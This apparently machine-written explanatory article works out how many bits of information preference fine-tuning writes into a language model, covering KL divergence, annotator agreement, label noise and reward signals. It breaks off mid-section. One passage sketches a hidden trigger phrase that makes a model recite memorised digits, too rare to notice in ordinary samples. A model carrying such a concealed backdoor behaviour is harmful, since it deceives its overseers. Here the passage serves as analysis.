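# How many bits of information preference fine-tuning writes into a language model

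## What does it mean to say that fine-tuning writes bits into a model?

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, in which developers adjust the model using judgements about which of two answers is better. By then the model has learned to predict text from a very large corpus, and it has usually learned from example conversations to answer a question instead of continuing it. Lambert (2026) writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this stage mostly teaches style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

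The information that preference fine-tuning adds to a model can be measured in bits, but information theory has several ways of counting them. For the same change to the same model, one method can give a single bit and another a million, and both can be correct.

### How preferences change a model

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response. The model is therefore a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, called a *policy* and written $\pi(y \mid x)$ for response $y$ and prompt $x$. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The model before preference fine-tuning is the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is the baseline for measuring change.

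The simplest way to change a policy is by imitation. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), developers collect example responses and adjust the weights $\theta$ so that the policy gives those responses more probability, token by token. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

Preference data consist of *comparisons*, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. Annotators often answer on a five- or eight-step scale, as Lambert recounts, but developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. The preferred response only has to be better than the other one, so it may still be incorrect or poor.

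Learning from such labels requires an assumption about how people produce them, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the probability that a person prefers one response to another is a logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

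When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 raises the probability for the higher-reward response to 73%, and a gap of 3 raises it to 95%. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these figures, so comparisons don't show how good the responses are in absolute terms. The Bradley-Terry model was originally used to match players in games. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that it remained unclear why it should suit language models, where annotators compare any given response with very few others. Any number of bits computed from Bradley-Terry probabilities depends on the assumption that it does.

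A *reward model* estimates the hidden score. It is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number, and its training loss, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Developers can then sample responses from the policy, score them with the reward model and raise the probability of those that score well. This is reinforcement learning, and its standard objective for language models subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

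$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

The last term is the KL divergence between the new policy and the old, explained below, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert describes researchers deciding how to use a "KL budget", the total divergence that training allows for one response or one conversation.

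The same training methods also work without human preferences when a program can check the answer and supply the reward, as it can on mathematics or programming tasks. GRPO, a common method for such tasks, samples several responses to a prompt and scores each by comparing its reward with the group's average. Much of the research on how many bits training needs concerns these tasks or SFT, so its numbers may not apply to training on preference comparisons.

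*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does away with the separate reward model. The best policy under the penalised objective is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, and one can read that relation backwards, so that every policy implies a reward. Write $\rho_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one. The implied reward is then $\beta \log \rho_\theta(y)$, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term cancels when one subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a loss that applies to the policy directly:

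$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\big].$$

When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, both ratios are 1, and the loss on every comparison is $-\log \tfrac12$, which is about 0.69 nats, or exactly 1 bit (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If training widens the difference inside the brackets to 2, the loss falls to 0.18 bits. The loss already measures information, for a reason that comes from coding theory.

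### Codes, entropy and divergence

Suppose a model opens its answers in one of three ways, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. We can encode the most common opening as 0 and the others as 10 and 11. No codeword is the beginning of another, so a receiver can decode a long string of them without separators. An opening takes 1.5 bits on average.

The pattern is general. For any probability distribution $P$ there is a code in which outcome $z$ takes $-\log_2 P(z)$ bits, apart from rounding, and when outcomes really do follow $P$ no other code is shorter on average. Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, calls the correspondence between probabilities and code lengths the most important observation of his tutorial. The average length is the *entropy*,

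$$H(P) = -\sum_z P(z)\log_2 P(z).$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because its tosses are easier to predict.

The SFT loss is therefore a code length, as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains. Encoding a response takes 3 bits under a policy that gives it probability 1/8. Training that raises the probability to 1/2 saves 2 of those bits.

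Now let the model change while the code stays the same. After training, the three openings have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and the old codewords cost 1.75 bits on average where a fresh code would cost 1.5. The waste of 0.25 bits is the *KL divergence* of the new distribution $P$ from the old distribution $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}\right].$$

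A language model can produce too many responses to sum over, so practitioners estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the new policy, computing the log-probability of each under both models, and averaging the differences. They often call it a "KL distance", but Lambert notes that it is not a true distance, since swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally gives a different number.

*Mutual information*, $I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$, measures how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose developers don't know whether people generally prefer polite or blunt answers, and consider the two equally likely. Their uncertainty is 1 bit. An annotator's label matches the general preference 90% of the time. After the developers see one label, their remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, the entropy of a 90/10 coin, so the label has supplied 0.53 bits.

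Processing data cannot increase its mutual information with another variable. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) sets out this result for Shannon's theory and, up to some precision, for its algorithmic counterpart. In training, this means an optimiser cannot extract more information about people's preferences from a set of labels than the labels carried.

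A binary label can have at most 1 bit of mutual information with the rule being learned, because mutual information is an average that never exceeds the entropy of either variable. Donoway and colleagues make a claim that seems to exceed this limit. They describe a learner with $m$ candidate rules and a single example that eliminates all but one of them, and they write that a binary label can then have mutual information of up to $\log m$ with the rule. One particular label can reduce the uncertainty by that much, but the average over possible labels is still at most 1 bit. For example, suppose there are 1,024 equally likely rules and exactly one predicts "yes" for a certain input. A "yes" provides 10 bits by identifying the rule, but it has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of occurring, so the label provides about 0.01 bits on average. The same paper's formal proposition limits what one example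 can add to its measure of absorbed information to the logarithm of the number of possible labels. For a yes-or-no label, this gives the safer figure of 1 bit.

All of this concerns exact reproduction, which takes more bits than approximate reproduction. Describing a million fair coin tosses exactly takes a million bits. If the receiver tolerates errors in 11% of them, about half a million bits are enough, and at 50% no bits are needed, because guessing gets half the tosses right on average. A *rate-distortion curve* gives the fewest bits needed at each tolerated level of error. For the fair coin it is $R(D) = 1 - H(D)$, where $D$ is the share of errors, up to one half, and $H(D)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $D$. The curve is steepest near zero error: going from 1% errors to none takes 0.08 more bits per toss, while going from 41% to 40% takes less than 0.01.

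### A model that becomes polite

Suppose a reference model is polite in half of its responses to any given prompt. Training makes it polite every time, without changing the relative probabilities of the polite responses. How many bits has training written into the model?

The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is 1 bit per response, whatever the response's length, because every polite response has become exactly twice as probable and $\log_2 2 = 1$. Divergences of independent responses add up, so the total over a million responses is a million bits. This means that the old model would have produced a million polite responses in a row with probability $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and that storing the new model's output in a code built for the old model takes a million more bits than storing it in a code built for the new one. The divergence in the opposite direction is infinite, because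 the new model gives zero probability to the blunt responses that make up half of the old model's output.

The divergence also depends heavily on how often the model was polite before training and how often it is polite afterwards. If the reference model had been polite in only one of every hundred responses, training it to be polite every time would give a divergence of 6.6 bits. If it had started at one half and training had stopped at 95% politeness, the divergence would be 0.71 bits, so the last five percentage points account for nearly a third of the one bit needed to go from one half to 100%.

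The *description length* of the new behaviour is a different quantity. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) define the complexity of a task, given a model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a target score with access to the model's weights. The target can be set at any level below a perfect score, so the definition gives a curve of length against performance, much like a rate-distortion curve. No algorithm can find the true minimum, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound. In practice, the description length of a behaviour is the length of the shortest program anyone has found.

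If the reference model follows instructions, a very short program can make it polite by putting the line "Always be polite." in front of every prompt. At eight bits per character, the line takes 136 bits, plus a little code to insert it. This length doesn't depend on how many responses the model writes.

The two counts are consistent, as shown by the example of sending the new model's responses to someone who has a copy of the old model. Without the rule, each response takes 1 extra bit. Sending the rule takes 136 bits once, and the responses then need no extra bits. Sending the rule therefore uses fewer bits in total after the 136th response, and 999,864 fewer after a million. The million bits measure how far the two models' outputs have diverged over a million uses, not how much one must know to turn one model into the other.

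The length of a description depends on what is already available. The line is short only because the reference model already responds to the word "polite" in the right way. Without that model, we would need a much longer program that produces fluent, courteous text from scratch.

*Label information*, the information that the preference labels carry about what people prefer, depends on what was uncertain beforehand. Suppose annotators compare a polite response with a blunt one 10,000 times, and depart at random from the general preference one time in ten. Given the responses, the labels have an entropy of about 4,690 bits, almost all of it from the annotators' noise. Whether people generally prefer polite or blunt responses had an entropy of only 1 bit, so the labels can't supply more than 1 bit about it, and a few dozen labels would have supplied nearly all of that. If the developers had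 started with 1,024 equally likely candidate rules, the labels could have supplied up to 10 bits about which rule was right, and the model's final behaviour might have been exactly the same.

A label with so little information can still produce a complex behaviour. Grünwald and Vitányi explain that a source with two possible messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, yet each message can be arbitrarily complex. Shannon entropy depends on the possible messages and their probabilities, while Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object, depends on the individual object. For example, one bit is enough to select one of two novels, however complex they are, if both are already available.

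*Absorbed information* is a different quantity, the part of the training signal that the weights take in and that lets the final model predict new data better. Donoway and colleagues measure it as excess description length, which compares code lengths during and after training. They analyse SFT and leave preference optimisation to further work, so the example here is a model that learns politeness by imitating polite responses. At the start, it needs 1 bit more to encode each example than the final model does. If this excess halves with every example, the total is 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, or 2 bits. If it halves only once in every hundred examples, the total is about 145 bits, even though both runs end with the same policy. An ideal learner that began with just two hypotheses, "always polite" and "polite half the time", and thought them equally likely, would have a total excess of about 1 bit. Donoway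 and colleagues regard this dependence on the training algorithm as desirable, since algorithms differ in how efficiently they learn. Absorbed information therefore depends on the training run as well as the behaviour learned.

Weights can also hold information that does not help prediction. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, earlier computed a similar difference, but they subtracted the final model's code length for the training data themselves and interpreted the result as the information that the trained parameters contain about those data. This choice matters when the data are noisy. A network that memorised all 10,000 labels above would contain roughly 4,690 bits about the annotators' lapses. Blier and Ollivier's measure would include those bits, but absorbed information excludes them because they do not help predict the next comparison. For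 the same reason, purely random labels give an expected absorbed information of zero, however long training lasts.

*Storage capacity* is the largest number of bits about arbitrary data that a set of trainable weights can hold. For instance, a LoRA adapter is a small set of trained low-rank matrices added to a frozen model, and its rank determines its size. An adapter made of a million 16-bit numbers can hold at most 16 million bits. Training it to produce politeness may change every one of those numbers, but the file's length before compression will be 16 million bits because of the adapter's design, so it is a poor measure of how much the adapter learned about politeness.

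Politeness combines a large total divergence with a short description, but a behavior can also combine a small divergence with a long description. Suppose training makes a model recite 10,000 particular random digits in reply to a secret phrase that occurs in one prompt out of a billion. By Grünwald's counting argument, fewer than one in a million random strings can be shortened by more than 20 bits, so the digits need a description of about 33,000 bits. The divergence on the secret phrase is also about 33,000 bits, but averaged over all prompts it is only 0.00003 bits per response, too little to notice in a sample of ordinary conversations. Conveying the digits through preference labels alone, at no more than 1 bit each, would take over 33,000 comparisons.

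## How many bits can a set of human comparisons contain?

A set of binary labels can supply at most one bit per label. HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from the AI company Anthropic, has about 161,000 comparisons, so the limit is about 161,000 bits, or 20 kilobytes. The labels supply less than this because they contain noise and some can be predicted from the others.

### Subtracting the annotators' noise

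Let $Y$ be the label on a comparison of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to prompt $x$, and let $R$ stand for the true rewards. The information that the label carries about the rewards is

$$I(Y;R \mid x,y_1,y_2) = H(Y \mid x,y_1,y_2) - H(Y \mid R,x,y_1,y_2).$$

The information a label carries about the rewards is the label's entropy, which is at most 1 bit, minus the uncertainty about the label that would remain for someone who knew the true rewards. That remaining uncertainty measures the annotator's noise. Suppose either response is equally likely to be the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the label then carries 0.16 bits if the rewards differ by 1 and 0.72 bits if they differ by 3.

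*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the data. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and chose the more helpful of two responses at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. If each label is right 70% of the time, noise takes up 0.88 of its one possible bit and leaves 0.12. The whole dataset then holds about 19,000 bits, as much as a plain text file of 2,400 characters.

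The figure of 70% often refers to something else, namely how often two annotators agree. Two annotators who are each right with probability $p$, and whose errors are independent, agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

An agreement rate of 70% therefore means that each annotator is right about 82% of the time. Each label then carries 0.31 bits, and the dataset carries about 50,000 bits.

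Both totals assume that every comparison is equally hard. If annotators instead always agreed on 40% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, they would still agree 70% of the time, but the average label would carry 0.40 bits. No other mixture of easy and hard pairs gives more bits per label at that agreement rate, so the dataset would hold between 50,000 and 64,000 bits.

The assumption of independent errors is harder to defend. Annotators who share a habit, such as favouring the longer answer, agree with each other for reasons unrelated to quality, and the formula counts their habit as information about quality.

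### How often annotators agree

For HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time. If the researchers' choices are treated as correct, each label carries 0.05 bits and the whole dataset about 8,000 bits. If researchers and crowdworkers are equally likely to be wrong, each label carries 0.20 bits and the dataset 32,000.

Agreement was higher in other early projects. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports agreement of 72.6% among the labellers who produced the training data and 77.3% among a separate group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that OpenAI had screened its labellers partly for agreement with the researchers. The survey also cites 73% agreement among researchers who compared summaries.

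Recent rates are no higher. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same 75 comparisons twice, three days apart, and chose the same response 68.0% of the time. The sample is small, but it suggests that much of the disagreement between annotators comes from each annotator's own inconsistency. People repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first called one response "much better", and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". By the formula above, a strong preference carries about 0.38 bits and a slight one about 0.13.

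The wording of the question also affects how many bits a comparison can contain. Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* (2023) agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Two separate labels on the same pair can therefore carry up to 0.55 bits in total, compared with 0.18 for the single label. Agreement was lower still, at 56.0%, when *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) asked people which of two arguments was more persuasive.

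| Source of the agreement rate | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts*, persuasiveness | 56.0% | 67% | 0.09 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall label | 61.7% | 74% | 0.18 |
| Bai and colleagues, researchers with crowdworkers | 63% | 75% | 0.20 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, same person twice | 68.0% | 80% | 0.28 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, training labellers | 72.6% | 84% | 0.36 |
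| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, separate group | 77.3% | 87% | 0.44 |

The accuracies and bits in the table follow from the formula, with independent errors and equally hard pairs.

Some datasets report agreement as a kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so it does not fit into the formula. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five annotators judged each pair on a six-step scale, and their raw judgements had a kappa of 0.489. Keeping only the three most similar judgements for each pair, and dropping the 10% of pairs on which even those were far apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22%, whose average judgement was near zero, raised it to 0.878. The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), was built with more than 6,400 annotators and has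 40,476 comparisons, with a kappa of 0.890 after similar filtering. Lambert counts these two among the largest recent human preference datasets released for models. Their agreement is high partly because the researchers discarded judgements that disagreed. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which did no such filtering, reports a kappa of 0.52 for three people who judged 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care conversations.

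Several judgements per pair make the label more reliable. If three annotators are each right 82% of the time, their majority label is right 91% of the time and carries 0.57 bits. They could supply up to 0.94 bits by each labelling a different pair.

Language models that act as annotators agree with each other much more often than people do, over 90% of the time in *TaP* (2025). Under the formula, 90% agreement would correspond to 0.70 bits per label. But models trained on similar text are likely to make similar mistakes, so a large part of their agreement may not reflect what people prefer.

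An annotator can also give more than a binary choice. A rating on a six-step scale can carry up to 2.6 bits, and some of the extra information is useful. When Wang and colleagues gave strong preferences more weight in the training loss, the reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. The annotators had also written short justifications, which contain far more bits than their choices. But a model trained to write a justification before its verdict scored 88.1, while the same kind of model trained on the verdict alone scored 90.0.

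### Comparisons repeat one another

Multiplying the bits per label by the number of labels assumes that each label adds new information. The 10,000 labels in the politeness example could supply no more than 1 bit in total, because they were all answers to the same yes-or-no question. There is more to learn about a realistic reward function, but its labels still repeat some of the same information.

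Suppose the reward depends on $d$ numbers, for instance the weights that people give to length, politeness and so on. With $n$ comparisons, the error in the estimate of each weight shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Four times as many comparisons halve the error, and halving the error is worth one more binary digit of precision. Each weight therefore gains about $\tfrac12\log_2 n$ bits, and the total is

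$$I(\theta; D_n) \approx \frac{d}{2}\log_2 n + \text{constant},$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights and $D_n$ the set of labels. The constant depends on how uncertain the weights were beforehand and how strongly the comparisons bear on them. The approximation needs many more comparisons than weights.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) offer a concrete value for $d$ in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They studied seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each pair, they took the difference between the numerical representations of the two responses. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each difference as a few active features from a longer list, in this case about four out of 32. They used a language model to describe each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", and a logistic regression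 to estimate how much each affected the label.

With 32 weights and 161,000 comparisons, the leading term of the formula is about 280 bits. Doubling the dataset would add only 16 bits. An earlier version of the work, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts account for much of the preference signal in six datasets, which would correspond to 43 to 86 bits.

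However, the 32 features capture only part of what predicts the labels. Movva and colleagues measure prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair in which the first response won gets a higher score than one in which it lost. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, the features reach 0.672 on average, and a reward model trained on the full text reaches 0.766. Movva and colleagues report that the features achieve 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, measured in AUC. The share is smaller in bits. If the scores for won and lost pairs follow bell curves of equal width, the features carry about 0.07 bits per label and the reward model about 0.17, which puts the features' share at about 40%. This is because information grows roughly with the square of the gain in AUC when predictions are close to chance.

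Evidence also suggests that the number of relevant weights is not fixed. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models' accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset's size. If 32 weights explained everything, a few thousand comparisons would be enough to estimate them, and accuracy would then stop rising. The continued gains suggest that more data reveal finer distinctions. The label information in HH-RLHF is therefore probably more than a few hundred bits, and well below the tens of thousands that come from multiplying.

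The responses being compared also affect which bits a dataset can supply. If both responses to every prompt are equally formal, the labels carry no information about formality. Movva and colleagues found that responses varied in different ways in two datasets whose annotators had received the same instructions. In PRISM, where 21 models wrote the responses, they differ mostly in style, tone and willingness to answer. In Community Alignment, where a single model wrote four answers with deliberately diverse values, they differ more in subject matter.

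Combining datasets also doesn't simply add their bits. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, refusing a request lowers a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers it by 14 points. The labels partly cancel when a reward model is trained on both datasets.

Some of what looks like noise is stable disagreement between people. Most annotators in Community Alignment prefer lists to paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% prefer paragraphs, so a label carries more information if the learner knows who gave it.

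### Writing the preferences down

If a dataset contains only a few hundred bits about what people prefer, a short text might be able to state them. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to produce such a text automatically. Their method gives a language model individual comparisons with their labels and has it propose principles that would explain them, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar principles, tests how well each one predicts the labels, and keeps the best. Finally, a language model uses these principles to label new pairs.

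The method often recovered the rules behind artificial datasets, where three rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, had generated 30 labels. The method had more difficulty with human labels. For AlpacaEval, a dataset with four annotators per comparison, the researchers derived principles from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. The principles did not improve GPT-4o's agreement with the labels, since its own judgement already matched most of them. When the researchers reversed every label, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the labels on its own and 66% with principles derived from the reversed data. In a larger test with 324 comparisons for training and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%.

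The rise from 27% to 66% shows that written principles can make a model judge against its usual preferences. But the answers at 66% carry less information about the labels than the answers at 27%, because a judge who is wrong 73% of the time becomes right 73% of the time if every answer is reversed. The single instruction "choose the response you like less" might therefore have beaten the principles. GPT-4o could predict about 73% of the unreversed labels without any principles, so it already had some of the information they contain. Given GPT-4o's prediction, encoding one of these labels takes about 0.84 bits instead of a full bit.

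The principles also do not literally compress such a small dataset. The labels on 65 comparisons take at most 65 bits. "Select the more polite output" has 29 characters and takes 232 bits at eight bits per character, so five principles of that length, the method's default number, take 1,160 bits. A judge that is right 66% of the time saves about 0.075 bits per label, so the dataset would need about 15,000 labels before the savings exceeded the length of the principles.

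On larger datasets, individual principles do save bits, but not many. Findeis and colleagues tested candidate principles on 7,490 comparisons from PRISM. "Select the response that is overly lengthy" applied to 97% of them and matched the label in 57.7% of those, which would shorten the encoding of all the labels by about 125 bits. A preference for numbered lists applied to 18% but matched the label in 71.6% of those, which would save about 185 bits. They caution that several sets of principles may fit the same labels equally well, and that a good fit doesn't show that annotators had those principles in mind.

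The features that Movva and colleagues extract account for more of the labelling than the principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. They took ten from each method on each of five datasets, and 43 of their 50 features helped predict the labels after accounting for the others and for length, compared with 28 of the 50 principles. They also used one feature to find pairs in the LMArena data in which one response refused a request and the other gave unsafe content, and they reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest cases. This raised a reward model's score on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing gives 25%. Reversing 1,000 binary labels changes 1,000 bits of data, but a description of the feature and a cut-off is enough to specify which labels to reverse.

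### The human judge as a narrow channel

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, argues that collecting more labels cannot overcome the limits of human judgement. He models feedback as a two-step chain in which what a person truly wants, $U$, shapes an internal judgement, $H$, which produces the visible feedback, $Y$. Each step can transmit only a limited amount of information, and the step that can transmit less limits the capacity, $C$, of the whole chain.

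The lower bound on error comes from Fano's inequality, which says that nobody can reliably identify one of $M$ possibilities from a message with much less than $\log M$ of information. Cao imagines $M$ equally likely targets, each with a suitable action. Taking the action that suits the true target costs at most $\varepsilon$, and a wrong choice costs at least $\varepsilon+\Delta$. The expected loss is then at least

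$$(\varepsilon+\Delta)\left(1-\frac{C+\log 2}{\log M}\right).$$

With 1,024 targets, a capacity of 0.31 bits, $\varepsilon=0$ and $\Delta=1$, the bound implies that the learner must be wrong at least 87% of the time. The formula does not include the number of labels, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot lower the error.

Cao's conclusion depends on his setup. In his definition, the learner chooses each action after seeing one piece of feedback and its context. The part of the proof that covers a whole dataset assigns every sample its own independent target, so one label gives no information about the target behind another, and more labels cannot help. But preference datasets exist because people's wishes have something in common. If one fixed target lies behind all the labels, $n$ of them can supply up to $nC$ bits, and in the example the lower bound falls to zero after 29 labels.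 Cao's learner also sees feedback on the case it must decide, whereas a trained policy has to answer prompts that nobody has labelled.

The upper bound uses PAC-Bayes theory, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. The limit depends on the KL divergence between the distribution of weights after training, $P$, and a distribution chosen before seeing the data, $Q$. This is a divergence between distributions over weights, not over responses. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

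$$\text{expected error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)+\log(1/\delta)}{2m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of labels. Cao shows that the average divergence is at most $mC$ plus terms for what the context reveals about the target, for noise that the model memorises, and for a poorly chosen $Q$. Dividing $mC$ by $2m$ leaves $\sqrt{C/2}$, which does not shrink as the dataset grows. For a capacity of 0.31 bits, or 0.22 nats, it is 0.33. A more informative judge has a larger $C$ and so gets a weaker guarantee. If a single reward function with 32 weights lies behind 161,000 labels and the divergence grows like $\tfrac{d}{2}\log n$, the corresponding term is only about 0.02.

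Cao does not measure any capacity, but names doing so as a priority for future work. Agreement rates cannot replace that measurement, because they show how consistently people judge, not how well their judgements reflect what they want. Some of his argument holds even without the assumption of separate targets. If no annotator notices a subtle error in a proof, the labels will be the same whether or not people would care about the error, so even a million labels will carry no information about whether they would.

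## How much of the signal reaches the model through each training method?

A dataset limits what a model can learn, and the training method determines which parts of the data can affect the weights. SFT uses every token of every response, whereas reinforcement learning can reduce a response of several thousand tokens to a single reward.

Under SFT, each target token adds to the loss the number of bits needed to encode it using the model's predictions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that gave every token equal probability would need about 17 bits per token. A pretrained model needs far fewer. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and Thinking Machines, September 2025) puts the usual loss at about 1 bit per token, so a response of 1,000 tokens presents about 1,000 bits.

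Only a few of those bits may concern success at the task. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the policy's own responses to a prompt would succeed, and that the example response is like a random pick from those. As with the model that became polite, a policy that produced only successful responses would encode the example in $\log_2(1/p)$ fewer bits. The difference is 1 bit if half of the policy's responses succeed, and 10 bits if one in 1,024 does. Almost all of the other bits specify which of the many possible successful responses the writer produced.

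### One reward for a whole response

Now suppose that the policy writes the response itself and a program replies only "right" or "wrong". If the policy succeeds with probability $p$, its pass rate, the reward has the same entropy as a coin that lands heads with that probability:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The reward $R$ can carry at most $H(p)$ of information about whatever it depends on, such as the correct answer $A$. Given the response $y$, the information is $I(R;A \mid y) = H(R \mid y) - H(R \mid A,y)$. The subtracted term can't be negative, and knowing the response can't raise the average uncertainty about the reward above $H(p)$.

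| Pass rate | Most bits per reward | Bits about success in one example response | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 0.008% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 6.6 | 7.7% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 57% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 99% |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 57% |
| 99% | 0.081 | 0.014 | 7.7% |

At low pass rates, an example of a successful response carries much more information than the reward for a single attempt, but no more than the rewards for all the attempts needed to find a success. A policy that succeeds once in 1,024 attempts needs 1,024 attempts on average to produce a success, and the rewards for those attempts carry up to 11.4 bits in total, compared with 10 bits for the example. Training on the example does save the computation that would be spent on failed attempts.

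The last column of the table matters for GRPO, which compares each reward with the average of its group. If all eight responses succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero, and the group doesn't change the policy except through any KL penalty. At a pass rate of 1%, this happens in more than 90% of groups.

A group of $K$ responses carries at most $K \cdot H(p)$ bits, the limit used in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). This limit is higher than it needs to be when a problem has one correct answer. All responses ending in "42", for example, get the same reward, so only the first of those rewards adds information. If the group contains $M$ different final answers, its rewards can form only $M+1$ patterns, one for each answer that might be right and one in which all are wrong. The group therefore carries at most $\log_2(M+1)$ bits, which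 is no more than 3.2 bits for eight responses and 5.1 bits for 32.

Richer feedback raises the limit. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Coach*, calculate that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, and a reward stored as a 16-bit number at most 16. Written feedback of 1,024 tokens, from a vocabulary of 150,000, could carry up to 17,600. To test written feedback, they used a language model to assess each response and turn the assessment into general advice. They gave the advice to a copy of the policy, then trained the policy towards the copy's token probabilities so that it would behave as if it had the advice too.

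Advice helped much less than the 5,000-fold difference in capacity might suggest. When the language model Qwen3-8B advised itself, its win rate on the AlpacaEval benchmark rose from 34.5% to 40.0%, compared with 37.3% for reinforcement learning from scores. When GPT-4o gave the feedback, scores did slightly better than advice on AlpacaEval, 38.2% against 37.4%, but advice did better on the other four benchmarks. Ye and colleagues caution that the capacity of the text doesn't measure how much useful supervision it contains. The advice would carry 17,600 bits only if every token were equally likely. At the usual 1 bit per token, it would carry about 1,000 bits, and some of those would only reflect the choice of words.

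### LoRA Without Regret

Schulman and his colleagues wanted to know when training a LoRA adapter works as well as full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's weights. They expected even tiny adapters to be enough for reinforcement learning because of an argument about information.

In policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO, each sampled response is an *episode*. It contributes an update

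$$G = \text{Adv} \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

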